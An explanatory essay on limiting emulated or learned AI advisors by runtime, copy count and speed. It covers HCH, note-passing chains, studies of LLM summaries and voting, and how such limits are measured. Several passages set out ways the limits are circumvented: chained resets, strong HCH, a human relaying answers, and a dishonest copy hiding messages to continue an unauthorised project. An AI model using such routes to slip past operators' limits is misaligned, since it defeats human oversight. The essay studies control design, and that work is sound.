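Suppose the health agency has a snapshot of Ruiz that has already read the laboratory plans, and it stops every copy after one hour. The first copy thinks about the plans and spends its last few minutes writing notes. The agency resets the program, and a fresh copy reads the notes and carries on. After 1,000 rounds, no copy has run for more than an hour, but together they may have done several hundred hours of thinking, with each part building on the one before.

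The total falls short of 1,000 hours because every copy spends time on the handover. If reading the notes takes r and writing them takes w, then:

new thinking = k × (τ − r − w)

If an emulated advisor spends 15 minutes of each one-hour round reading and 5 writing, 1,000 rounds leave about 667 hours for thinking, or nearly 17 forty-hour weeks. At a speedup of s = 100, the whole chain takes ten hours of calendar time.

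The notes can't keep growing. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 15,000 words in an hour. If every copy adds 100 words, the notes reach that length after 150 rounds, and reading them then takes a copy's whole hour. Each copy therefore has to rewrite the notes instead of adding to them, and anything it leaves out is lost to every later copy.

How much connected thought the agency gets therefore depends on the chain length (k) and on how much information passes from one round to the next.

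### Factored cognition and HCH

Factored cognition means solving a large problem by splitting it into short pieces of thinking for separate workers, who each see only their own piece. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, call a piece "self-contained" if someone can solve it without knowing about the wider task. A worker might do one step of a hard physics problem without seeing the problem or even knowing that it is about physics.

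The best-known design of this kind is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers as the same person would if they had the machine too. Ruiz can consult a copy of Ruiz, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano proposed this as a definition of a person's considered judgement. Nobody could run the full version because it is infinite.

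A finite version is easy to picture. Let each copy have one hour of thinking and ask up to ten questions, with a pause while it waits for answers, and let the tree stop three levels below the top. The number of copies is:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111

If every copy asks its ten questions at once, the longest chain of dependent thinking passes through about one copy on each level, so it lasts at most about four hours. If every copy instead waits for each answer before choosing its next question, all 1,111 hours can form a single chain, even though from outside the agency has still asked only one question.

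HCH comes in a weak and a strong version, which differ in what one copy can pass to another. In weak HCH, a copy answers one question and disappears. Copies exchange only the text of the question and the answer, and a follow-up goes to a new copy that needs the background explained again. In strong HCH, a copy stays available, so Ruiz can keep its address and consult it again later. She can also put the addresses of other copies in her messages. A copy that has studied the air ducts could answer twenty follow-up questions and remember all of them.

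If each of those answers takes an hour, the duct copy has run for twenty hours. Strong HCH therefore gets around a runtime limit unless operators add up a copy's time across all its questions. Weak HCH keeps every copy within the limit automatically, but it still allows chains because a question can include several pages of notes.

### Do short pieces add up to long thinking?

One argument that a chain of short queries can rebuild long thinking starts from an ordinary decision, such as where to buy a house. Someone with unlimited time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and judge each one for safety, price and so on. With many copies instead, they could send one copy to judge each feature of each neighbourhood. Other copies would combine those judgements into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and others would compare the verdicts in pairs until one neighbourhood was left.

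Christiano expects that people in such a tree would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person has only a short time. He doesn't claim that the tree would do better than one person thinking for as long as they liked. Some defenders of HCH ask for less. They think it would be enough for a large team of copies of a non-expert to do as well as an expert, whether or not the team's work resembled one long train of thought.

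Yudkowsky's main challenge is about ideas that no copy runs long enough to learn. He imagines copies that each run for one day, starting with arithmetic and able to understand algebra by evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on the mathematics of curvature. Their notes wouldn't help much, because a reader needs calculus to follow them and has only a day to learn it. He sees no everyday analogy that could replace the mathematics, and doubts that someone who didn't know calculus would think of one anyway.

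The copies might still succeed by following written rules that none of them understood, as a clerk might carry out a computer program by hand. Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces Chinese sentences by following instructions, without understanding them. The copies' good character would then no longer protect anyone, just as it doesn't when an operator hides a harmful project in harmless-looking questions.

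Under a runtime limit, if Ruiz's copies must understand everything they do, the chain can't go far beyond what she could learn in an hour. If they needn't, the chain may go much further, but the further it goes, the less her judgement counts. Yudkowsky is less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he thinks could do good things, though he still expects some problems.

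Christiano accepts that well-meaning copies could unintentionally carry out a harmful search for solutions. He thinks a system becomes dangerous through particular kinds of optimisation, and he has never argued that a system is safe whenever its parts are. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that don't do those kinds of optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He thinks whether this can produce enough ability depends on how well thinking can be divided, and he would rather settle that by experiment than by argument.

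John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that hard problems divide well enough. Companies already split large problems among people who each see only a part, and they often do it badly. Defenders ask why copies would have the same trouble, since they share the same aims and could be made in any number. One reply is that identifying which pieces of work contributed to a good result is hard, and extra workers don't make it easier.

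In Ruiz's case, the disagreement is about who notices which questions to ask. Copies can easily divide the work of checking 1,000 valves, but a suspicion that a whole design rests on a mistake is harder to divide, because it may build up slowly from many small puzzles. A copy that sees one puzzle has no reason to be suspicious, and a copy that reads a summary of them sees only what earlier copies thought worth mentioning. Ruiz does have an advantage over Yudkowsky's imagined copies, since she starts each hour with a career's knowledge of microbiology. His objection applies to her mostly when a problem needs a field she has never studied.

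### Why the time limits were short

HCH used short thinking times for a practical reason, though they can look like a way to keep AI under control. Christiano wanted to train models to approximate HCH by imitation. A person works with several copies of a model, developers train a new model to imitate what the group produces, and the process repeats with the new model. Developers can collect a very large number of examples of people thinking for ten minutes, but they could never collect as many of people thinking for 1,000 days. One researcher explained in October 2019 that the time limit was normally there to save cost, and only had to be long enough for some useful thinking.

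Honesty was the feature meant to provide safety. Each copy should put all its effort into answering its question, and everything it passes on should be in plain English that the operator can read. According to a comment on Goldhaber and Evans's post, the hope was for a basic unit that was "cheap" and "honest". Honesty matters more than the time limit because, even if every copy stopped on time, a dishonest one could hide a message in its answer, and a later copy could pick it up and continue a project that nobody had authorised.

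The agency's one-hour rule may reduce the resources needed to train a learned imitator. A brain emulation needs no examples of Ruiz's behaviour, so the rule lacks even that benefit, and the agency would be using it for a purpose that the designers of these schemes did not mainly have in mind.

### People taking ten-minute turns

The research organisation Ought tested chains of short queries on people, using two web apps described in its *Progress update* (2018). Mosaic made participants divide a question into a tree of smaller questions, as in HCH, while Relay let them choose how to split up a problem.

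In the Relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and some code to a player who had seen none of it. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. The average of 72 minutes per problem is within the range for one person, but the time was spread unevenly and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not carefully compare relays with people working alone, so they conclude only that relays are probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

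Their account of what went wrong is more useful than the score. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code remained to the end because the program had become too complicated for anyone to find it in ten minutes. One participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes so that others could skip parts, and some spent their turns tidying up.

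More explanation can sometimes make results worse. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which people passed on advice about using a tool, and those who received a theory of why it worked could do worse than those who didn't. The researchers suspected that a theory made people stop experimenting too early. If one copy of Ruiz wrote "the filters are fine, the problem must be the doors", the next fifty copies could likewise stop experimenting too early.

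The agency's chain would have some advantages over these. Ruiz would have an hour rather than ten minutes, and she would be reading notes by someone with exactly her habits. The participant who ran out of time also said that the relay felt like returning to one's own project after a break. But Ruiz's problem is much larger than a puzzle that takes an afternoon at most. Supporters of factored cognition didn't expect a few dozen people to solve very hard problems. They hoped to do that with much larger trees in which many of the steps were automated.

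### Language models that pass notes to themselves

Language models provide better evidence, because researchers can run thousands of long chains with them. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), Wu, Qu and colleagues had a small model work on a problem, write a summary of one or two paragraphs, delete its reasoning and start again from the summary. They trained it with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word. On problems from a mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens of reasoning to nearly 70% with 512,000.

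The method works because the model is better at improving an earlier attempt from its summary than at solving the problem from scratch. In one example, the summary gives a proposed answer, and the next round begins by checking it. By contrast, models that reason in one long run often become repetitive once they exceed the length they were trained on.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason in stretches of 8,000 tokens. At each break, the model keeps only the question, the opening of its reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens. It was trained to think for up to 24,000 tokens in total, but it could solve some competition problems that needed as many as 140,000. A model trained to reason without breaks stopped improving at about the length it had trained on.

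A learned imitator built on models like these may therefore think more deeply in a chain of short runs than in one long run, because the resets keep each run within the range where the model works well. Limiting the length of each run but allowing notes to carry over could make such an advisor stronger.

How much information the notes must hold depends on the task. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a model solved a list of problems in order, and every 2,048 tokens the researchers replaced its reasoning with a summary of at most 256 tokens. With trained summaries, accuracy stayed at about 80%. The summaries mostly needed to record how far along the list the model was, and 90% of the trained ones recorded which problems were finished, compared with 52% of the untrained ones.

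Crosswords are harder to split across short queries because the solver has to keep track of the whole grid. Aghajohari and colleagues chose them to make their method fail, since the words found so far can take up more room than the text carried between queries allows. Larger models with no training in the method still did fairly well, but the crosswords exposed its limits. On mathematics, the small model did slightly worse when it carried 2,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and clearly worse with 1,000.

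A reader can also invent what the notes leave out. *InftyThink+* (2026) warns that training can cause this. If the training examples show a model continuing from a summary with details the summary doesn't contain, the model learns to make up such details. A learned imitator of Ruiz might claim to remember that an earlier copy had tested a valve when the notes never mentioned a test.

Most of these results come from mathematics problems with short answers that are easy to check. A safety review has no known correct answer to check against, and its notes would have to record half-formed suspicions as well as findings.

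### How errors grow, and what voting changes

If every step must be right and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability p^k. At p = 0.999, that gives:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If a copy of Ruiz made a fatal mistake in only one hour out of a thousand, 63% of thousand-hour chains would still fail. This estimate is pessimistic because later copies can sometimes find and correct an error, as Wu and colleagues' model does when it checks its previous answer. But errors often survive, as one bug did through 41 players in the Relay experiment.

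Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reduce errors by voting at every step. They ask the model the same small question repeatedly until one answer is d votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

At p = 0.999, each additional vote of lead makes an error at a given step about a thousand times less likely:

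| Required lead (d) | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right | Chance that 1,000,000 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Reaching a lead of three votes takes slightly more than three answers per step on average, so the agency would need about 3,000 hours of Ruiz's time for a chain of 1,000 one-hour steps. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, so a chain 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

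Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Language models working alone had failed at more than five or six disks. The researchers had each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, choose one move, and showed it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They accepted a move once it led by three votes, and threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model had become confused. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

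This is strong evidence that short calls can carry out a very long procedure, but the model didn't have to find the procedure because every call was given the strategy. A few lines of text also fully describe a position in the game. Meyerson and colleagues separate "execution" from "insight" and say their experiment tests only execution. They report promising early results from a system that also divides up the problem, though the task there was multiplying large numbers.

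Voting would be harder to use on Ruiz's review, because the votes in the puzzle had to match exactly and two copies of Ruiz would describe the same flaw in different words. Voting also makes things worse when the most common answer is wrong. If Ruiz judges a certain kind of seal correctly only 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces that to 23%. Even in the puzzle, where every move was equally simple, a few steps were unusually error-prone for no obvious reason, and one of them took 18 rounds of voting. Copies from one snapshot tend to make the same mistakes, so long chains would probably fail at the steps where those mistakes occur.

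Meyerson and colleagues think tiny steps are good for safety, because operators can restrict the information each call gets and check what it does. That is true of a call that moves a disk. But Yudkowsky objects to giving a copy of Ruiz such a narrow view, since a person who sees only one step can't judge what the whole chain is for.

### Three ways to restrict a chain

The agency could limit the number of rounds. If each copy runs for one hour and the limit is ten rounds, no line of thought can exceed ten hours, however the copies arrange their notes. Quick questions would be unaffected, but a review that needs forty hours of connected thinking would be impossible. The count has to include rounds between copies as well as the agency's own questions, or a single question to an HCH-like tree would get around the limit. For example, the agency could label everything a copy writes with a number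 one higher than the highest number on anything the copy has read, and refuse to start a copy on material labeled ten.

It could instead allow any number of rounds but keep the notes short. A limit of 200 words leaves plenty of room for "valves 1 to 340 checked, continue from 341" and very little for a new theory of how the virus spreads. Routine work would continue almost as before, and the limit would mainly reduce the deeper thinking that the runtime limit was supposed to prevent, but it would also reduce the most valuable part of a good review. Small messages can still add up: twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million (2^20), if each question depends on the answers so far. And a note like "see file 7" is short only if file 7 is too, so the limit has to cover everything a copy can read that another copy wrote.

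The strictest option is to forbid carried notes, so that every copy sees only the original documents. Serial depth then stays at one hour, as long as the questions don't depend on earlier answers. The agency can still collect separate opinions and count votes, because a simple program can compare the answers without any copy reading them. But it can't have a fresh copy check a finished report, since the report is a message from one copy to another. It would therefore lose one of its easiest protections against mistakes. Allowing a single round of checking would restore most of that protection and raise the maximum depth from one hour to two.

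Staff could also read all the notes before passing them on. At 15 minutes per set, reading the notes from 1,000 rounds would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, while the copies could finish the same chain in ten hours at s = 100. The check would catch visible mistakes and strange proposals, but not a hidden message that the reader couldn't recognise.

### The person who remembers

Even if no copy can read another's work, the agency's employees remember what the copies told them. On Monday, a copy tells an engineer that the door seals may corrode. On Tuesday she asks a fresh copy which cleaning chemicals would corrode them, and on Wednesday she asks another what would happen if staff used those chemicals near the air filters. The copies have passed no notes to each other, but the engineer has formed a chain by including part of an earlier answer in each later question.

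This channel is slow. If she asks eight questions a day, 1,000 rounds take 125 working days, and running the copies faster makes almost no difference, because at s = 100 each answer takes only 36 seconds. She can also stop when an answer makes no sense or the questions start to lead in a direction she doesn't want. If she just pastes each answer into the next question, the channel becomes fast and nobody judges what passes through it.

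The agency could stop her from building such a chain by having a different employee ask each question and forbidding the employees to discuss the answers. But someone has to put the answers together to decide whether to build the laboratory, and that person can always ask another question.

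## How much useful work is left under different combinations of limits?

In practice the health agency would set several limits at once, and their combined effect is easy to misjudge. Three packages show the range. The first is one copy of Ruiz at human speed for a 40-hour working week. The second is ten copies at human speed in five daily eight-hour sessions, with fresh copies starting each session from the snapshot and reading the previous day's notes. The third is 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed, with no resets.

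Copies that run without resets have to sleep and rest as Ruiz does, so the figures for the third package count only 40 working hours in each subjective week:

| Package | Labour in one calendar week | Serial depth | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 40 hours | 40 hours | Ruiz herself |
| Ten copies, five chained sessions | 400 hours | 40 hours | A team of ten |
| 1,000 copies at s = 100 | 4,000,000 hours | 4,000 hours | More than any institution |

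The ten copies can do more than one person, but they can't take a line of thought any further in a week than she could. They are also somewhat weaker than ten human colleagues, who would remember Monday's work on Tuesday and wouldn't all have the same blind spots. If each copy spends an hour of each session reading notes and half an hour writing them, handovers take up 75 of the 400 hours and the depth falls to 32.5 hours.

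The third package does as many hours of work as 100,000 full-time employees, but it achieves more than they would. With a parallelization exponent of 0.7, its 1,000 copies are equivalent to 126 perfectly coordinated workers, each doing 100 weeks of work in the week. A human organisation with the same exponent would need about 720,000 people to achieve as much, because adding people brings diminishing returns, and no number of people would be enough for problems that need great depth.

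### Loosening one limit at a time

Suppose the agency starts with the ten copies and relaxes one or two of the rules:

| Change to the ten-copy package | Labour in one calendar week | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 hours | 40 hours |
| No resets | 400 hours | 40 hours, and 40 more every week after that |
| 1,000 copies | 40,000 hours | 40 hours |
| s = 100, day and night | 168,000 hours | 40 hours |
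| s = 100, day and night, with chains of any length | 168,000 hours | 16,800 hours |

At s = 100, a chain of five sessions takes 24 minutes, so the agency can run 420 of them in a week. Ten copies, the most the cap allows, can then do the work of 4,200 copies keeping office hours at human speed. A limit on copies therefore achieves little without a limit on speed.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where no copy runs for longer than eight hours but the serial depth is four times that of the package with no resets. Every session starts with a rested copy, so no time is lost to sleep. Poor notes would reduce this depth a great deal, but an agency that kept its strict runtime limit and dropped the other two might well think it was being more careful than it was.

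Dropping the resets has almost no effect in the first week. But after a year of 45 working weeks, each copy has 1,800 hours of connected experience, compared with 40 under the original package if nothing carries over from week to week.

### Three imaginary companies

Labour and depth are inputs, and halving them doesn't necessarily halve the results. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies with equal total computing power to help judge how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did all of it. The comparison also gives a rough idea of what an organisation loses when its time and workforce shrink together.

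| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mix after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

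AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of thinking in a calendar year.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp does in its week. They then argue that the step up to AutomatedCorp should matter at least as much as the step down to SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp would be at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp. Their best guess is around 20 times. Both numbers are guesses. The argument is mainly a challenge to people who think that SlowCorp would be much slower than a normal company but that AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster.

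Going from AutomatedCorp to NormalCorp cuts labour by a factor of 2,500, since there are 50 times fewer people with 50 times less time, but the guessed loss of progress is a factor of 20. Going on to SlowCorp cuts labour by another factor of about 250, and progress by a guessed factor of at least 10. If the guesses are anywhere near right, severe limits reduce progress a lot, but far less than they reduce labour. Copies of Ruiz would also keep her ability, whereas each step down in the table includes a drop in quality.

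Most of the loss comes from reducing thinking time. Greenblatt and Lifland apply a parallelization exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each of these changes in headcount changes the amount of useful work by a factor of only about three. A 50-fold change in time changes it by the full factor of 50. On these assumptions, an organisation that must cut either workers or thinking time by a factor of 50 should cut workers.

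### What the commenters disputed

Several people who commented on *Slow corporations* doubted that the two steps are comparable. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher and wouldn't know how to use them. AI companies have built their methods around the present ratio of people to computers, so any company whose ratio suddenly changed a lot would do badly. A fair comparison would use a SlowCorp from a world where researchers had always been this scarce, but the commenter couldn't imagine that world well enough to guess anything about it.

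How much a limit disrupts the health agency depends on how long people have had to adapt to it. An agency that suddenly lost its 1,000 fast copies would be in chaos, but one that had only ever had ten slow copies would have learned to send them the hard questions and do the rest itself.

Another objection was that faster thinkers can't run more large experiments on the same computers. Many ideas that help a small AI model fail on a large one, so companies test them at close to full scale. The reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, for which it could run many such tests. This would give up about four years' worth of progress in methods, but might be a good trade if its research went fast enough.

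A third commenter thought that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred the estimate of 10 to the estimate of 20. Another suspected that the returns from thinking longer between experiments diminish quickly, because researchers develop their sense of what to try mostly by running experiments.

Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a week is an especially awkward length of time for people, who need days just to get started, so the step down to SlowCorp probably hurts more than the step up helps. They also discuss a wheat farm, which would fail with 100 times less water but would grow hardly any more wheat with 100 times more. They doubt that AI research is like this, because its computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without the extra becoming useless. Laboratory science may be closer to the wheat farm. If the agency has one laboratory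 and a hundred engineers, it may already have about as much advice as it can use.

### Longer thinking or more attempts

Researchers have compared running time with the number of copies more directly in language models. They give a model a fixed amount of computation and let it either work on one line of thought for longer or make several separate attempts and choose among them. The results differ by task and are mostly relevant to learned imitators.

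Longer thinking has a clear advantage when each step needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls such problems "inherently serial" and argues that no amount of parallel hardware can solve them efficiently. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Two long roads never meet, and each is a string of towns with meaningless names. A solver is given the town at one end of a road and two candidate towns, and has to say which candidate is at the other end. It can ask only which towns are next to a given town.

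If each road is L steps long, L − 1 questions are enough to find the answer. A solver that stops after (L − 2)/2 questions or fewer is right exactly half the time, however it chooses them. Voting among many such solvers doesn't help, because their answers are no better than coin tosses.

Now let L = 40 and suppose a copy of Ruiz needs an hour for each question. A copy that stops after eight hours has asked eight questions and knows nothing useful, and neither do ten thousand separate copies with the same limit. A chain of five copies, each passing the name of the last town to the next, can ask 40 questions, which is one more than it needs, so for this problem a short note between sessions helps more than any number of extra copies.

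Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested language models on more complicated road networks. In some cases, making up for a small cut in the length of reasoning required a large increase in the number of attempts. These results show that such problems exist, but not how common they are. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) offers some evidence from a less artificial task, in which a model has to carry out a long procedure without making a mistake. Majority voting among separate answers helped only slightly, and far less than spending the same number of tokens on step-by-step reasoning.

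Longer thinking also did better in some studies of mathematics and programming. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, had five models either revise their work repeatedly or make separate attempts and vote, with equal token budgets. Revision won 43 of 45 comparisons on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In the most extreme case, revision scored 76.7% and voting scored 30.0%. But each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. Some of the separate attempts may have run out of tokens before finishing, while the revising model could carry on where it had stopped.

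Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tested a model on 456 hard programming problems and allowed it far more tokens. With about 160,000 tokens per problem, the model solved about 49% when it checked and repaired one program, compared with 45% when it wrote several programs and chose the best. Repairing stopped raising the score at about 55%. Running 16 of these repair processes in parallel raised it to about 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens per problem. Extra attempts therefore became useful once a single attempt had stopped improving, because different attempts tried different strategies.

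Separate attempts work better than one long attempt when longer thinking turns into needless second-guessing. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, when reasoning models had a budget of 16,000 tokens, separate attempts were about 22% more accurate than one attempt prolonged by repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more. This result may be so unlike Zhang and colleagues' because being told to keep thinking is different from finding and repairing a particular mistake.

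Separate attempts also work well when something other than the model can pick the best one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five cheap models on 350 tasks. On programming, each model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the example tests supplied with the problem. This solved 31 more cases than a single attempt and lost none that the single attempt had solved. When a model instead wrote three programs and judged them itself, the average score fell by 8.6 percentage points. Most of the loss came from judging stages that returned no answer. Keeping the first program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points.

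Having a model review its own work every two steps cut its successes on app-based office tasks from 78 to 55 out of 160. Yang and colleagues set maximum budgets but did not match what each method actually used, so their results are weaker evidence about equal computation than the other studies' results.

More attempts help least on problems far beyond the model's ability. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems, each new one often takes exponentially more attempts. On realistic mixtures of searching, coding and using tools, neither longer runs nor repeated attempts are reliable. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) found that longer runs soon stopped helping and sometimes made a model lose answers it had got right earlier. With several runs, at least one was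 more likely to produce a correct answer, but the models often failed to choose it.

A copy of Ruiz would presumably be better than these models at knowing when to stop and which answer to trust. Even so, it seems sensible to choose limits by task and to be least strict about depth when a task's steps depend on one another.

### Which jobs fit which package

| Job | What it needs most | Smallest package that suits it |
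|---|---|---|
| A second opinion | One fresh reading | One copy for a few hours |
| A forecast | Several separate estimates | Ten copies for four hours, with no chain |
| Reviewing a plan | Wide coverage, then checking | Ten copies in five sessions |
| A proof | Depth, with exact notes | One copy for a week, or a longer chain with a proof checker |
| A multi-year research programme | Years of accumulated understanding | None of the restricted ones |

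The limits take away almost nothing useful from a second opinion, because a doctor who wants another doctor to look at a scan doesn't want 4,000 hours of thought about it. The forecast uses the same 40 hours of labour as one copy working for a week, but divides them among ten separate estimates. It is uncertain whether ten estimates are better than one very well-considered estimate, and Yang and colleagues didn't test forecasts or proofs. Ten short attempts should do better if most of Ruiz's errors come from what she happens to think of first, but one long attempt should do better if most come from not having read enough.

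The ten-copy package is most useful for the review. On Monday, each copy reads the plans separately and lists its concerns. On Tuesday, ten fresh copies read the lists and cross out any concerns based on a misreading. Copies follow up the remaining concerns on Wednesday and Thursday, and on Friday two write the report while the others look for mistakes in it. A single copy could produce a decent review in the same week, but nobody would have checked it. The 1,000 fast copies could examine every conceivable accident, but they would probably produce more warnings than the agency's engineers could read before the building opened.

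Proofs lose less than other work when they are split across a long chain of sessions, and the finished work is easier to trust. An emulated mathematician can hand over a list of results it has already proved, and the next copy can build on them without knowing how anyone found them. If the copies write in a formal language, an ordinary program can check each step. The agency could then allow hundreds of sessions without having to trust any of them, though a week of connected thought may still be too short to find the idea a hard proof needs.

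A five-year research programme at 1,800 hours a year has a depth of 9,000 hours. The 1,000 fast copies could reach that depth in a little over two weeks. Ten copies at human speed would need five years, as people do, and could finish only if the agency let them pass on what they had learned instead of starting fresh every Monday.

### Patient research

Of the uses for emulated people, strict limits most clearly rule out what Adam Jermyn, a co-author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, calls "patient research". An operator asks a very strong predictor what researchers would have written after working for a very long time on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Ideally, the predicted world strictly bans machine learning, to keep dangerous AI out of it, and its researchers spend thousands of years on a solution that a computer can check. Jermyn argues that if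 people can solve the problem at all, a perfect model of that much research should return the solution.

None of the restricted packages comes close to allowing 1,000 subjective years of thought. Even at s = 100, a brain emulation would need ten calendar years to do that much thinking. A learned predictor might produce the result directly, but any properly defined limit on subjective time would still count the 1,000 years it had predicted.

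Jermyn doesn't expect a perfect model, and his advice for an imperfect one is much closer to the ten-copy package. He suggests asking for five years of research at a time, in many separate versions, and steering some of them towards the questions that seem most important. One could also ask for an essay, dated five years ahead, in which a leading researcher explains what they wish the field had worked on instead, which would reveal a dead end before anyone spent time on it.

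This works if alignment is a broad problem that splits into many parts. If it is a deep one, the five-year versions won't solve it between them, and chaining them creates a new risk. Suppose the operator takes the first five years of research, presents it to the model as already existing today, and asks for the next five. Because no human could plausibly have produced five years of work overnight, the model may predict that an AI wrote it and start imitating that AI. A brain emulation of Ruiz would be surprised to find such good notes, but it would not start imitating an AI.

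### A million copies on the safety problem

People who find strict limits pointless can make a strong case. The world already has many microbiologists, and a copy of Ruiz that works at her speed for a week does about what she could do for a consultant's fee. An emulation offers scale, which no consultant can. If the copy is good enough to trust for a week, then limiting it to a week removes most of the reason for building it, possibly at a time when other AI systems are becoming dangerous and human researchers are too few and too slow.

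The AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth proposed a gradual method for making imitations of people more capable while keeping them trustworthy. In 2025, a commenter granted, for the sake of argument, that developers could find a learning program that matched how one particular adult thinks and learns, and asked, "aren't we already done?" He suggested running a million copies of the imitation at 100 times human speed and having them work together on the risks from AI. He thought this was much simpler than Wyeth's method and no less likely to work.

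If even a small part of the group's 100 million subjective years per calendar year were useful, it would exceed all the work people have ever done on the problem.

Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years. The imitator would be far outside its training data, and it isn't clear what a right answer would be, since no human has lived that long. He agreed that shorter runs on many problems at once would be powerful, but presumed they would be much less capable than other systems that are easier to build. He therefore wanted to look for safe ways to improve an imitation besides running it faster, and thought people would eventually need a plan for going past human quality anyway.

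The first part of Wyeth's reply is a stronger argument against running each copy for a long time than against running many copies. A million copies that each stopped after one subjective year and were replaced by fresh ones would do just as much work in total, and nobody would have to trust an imitation of a thousand-year-old. The second part, about the drawbacks of short runs, is a presumption that depends on the question Jermyn left open. If the safety problem is broad, a million short-lived researchers could make enormous progress on it, and Wyeth's reply does little to justify a strict cap on N. If the problem is deep, they might mostly rediscover one another's first-year results.

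### The case for a weak advisor

Limits look less wasteful if trust is scarcer than labour. The agency emulated Ruiz because it wanted her judgement in particular on a decision that somebody would have to defend afterwards, not because it lacked people who could read building plans. For that purpose, a copy that works within the range developers have tested is more useful than a stronger one that nobody can vouch for.

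The agency can also use only as much work as its staff can absorb. Suppose that an employee needs one hour to read and question the results of 40 hours of a copy's work. Ten copies then create ten hours of reading each week, which one person can manage alongside other duties. The 1,000 fast copies create 100,000 hours, enough to occupy 2,500 full-time readers. An agency with five full-time readers would have 200 hours a week for reading, enough to check 8,000 of the 4 million hours of work. It would have to take the rest on trust or throw it away. The package could therefore be cut to a five-hundredth of its size without the agency losing any work that it could have checked.

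Some uses need far less than a week. In another discussion of his plan, Wyeth suggested running an emulation for only twenty seconds while the real person is thinking. It would predict whether they were about to regret their latest step of reasoning and, if so, warn them before they continued. He added that ensuring the predicted regret was tied to something real would take work. Even a brain emulation without long-term memory might keep behaving plausibly for twenty seconds. A person would also judge each warning as it came.

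An advisor like this would catch mistakes, but it wouldn't solve alignment, and it would be little help against a rival who had accepted no limits. That is a serious loss for people who hope emulated experts will get humanity through the arrival of much more powerful AI, and it is one reason they would be tempted to relax the rules. The health agency has an easier choice because it can wait for its review.

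## Can the limits be measured and kept?

Ruiz runs at human speed and in only ten copies because the agency's staff chose those settings, not because of anything in her character. They could run the same program at s = 100 with a thousand copies. The limits therefore protect people only if someone can check the real settings and the people in control don't change them.

### A clock for one kind of emulation

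Each step of a brain emulation advances the brain by a known interval, so counting steps measures subjective time. With the 0.1-millisecond steps assumed in the LessWrong memo, a subjective second takes 10,000 steps and a subjective hour takes 36 million. The agency can enforce a limit of one subjective hour by stopping each copy after 36 million steps, however fast the hardware is. An inspector can also work out s by comparing the step count with an ordinary clock. Someone could tamper with the step counter, but inspectors would know to check for that.

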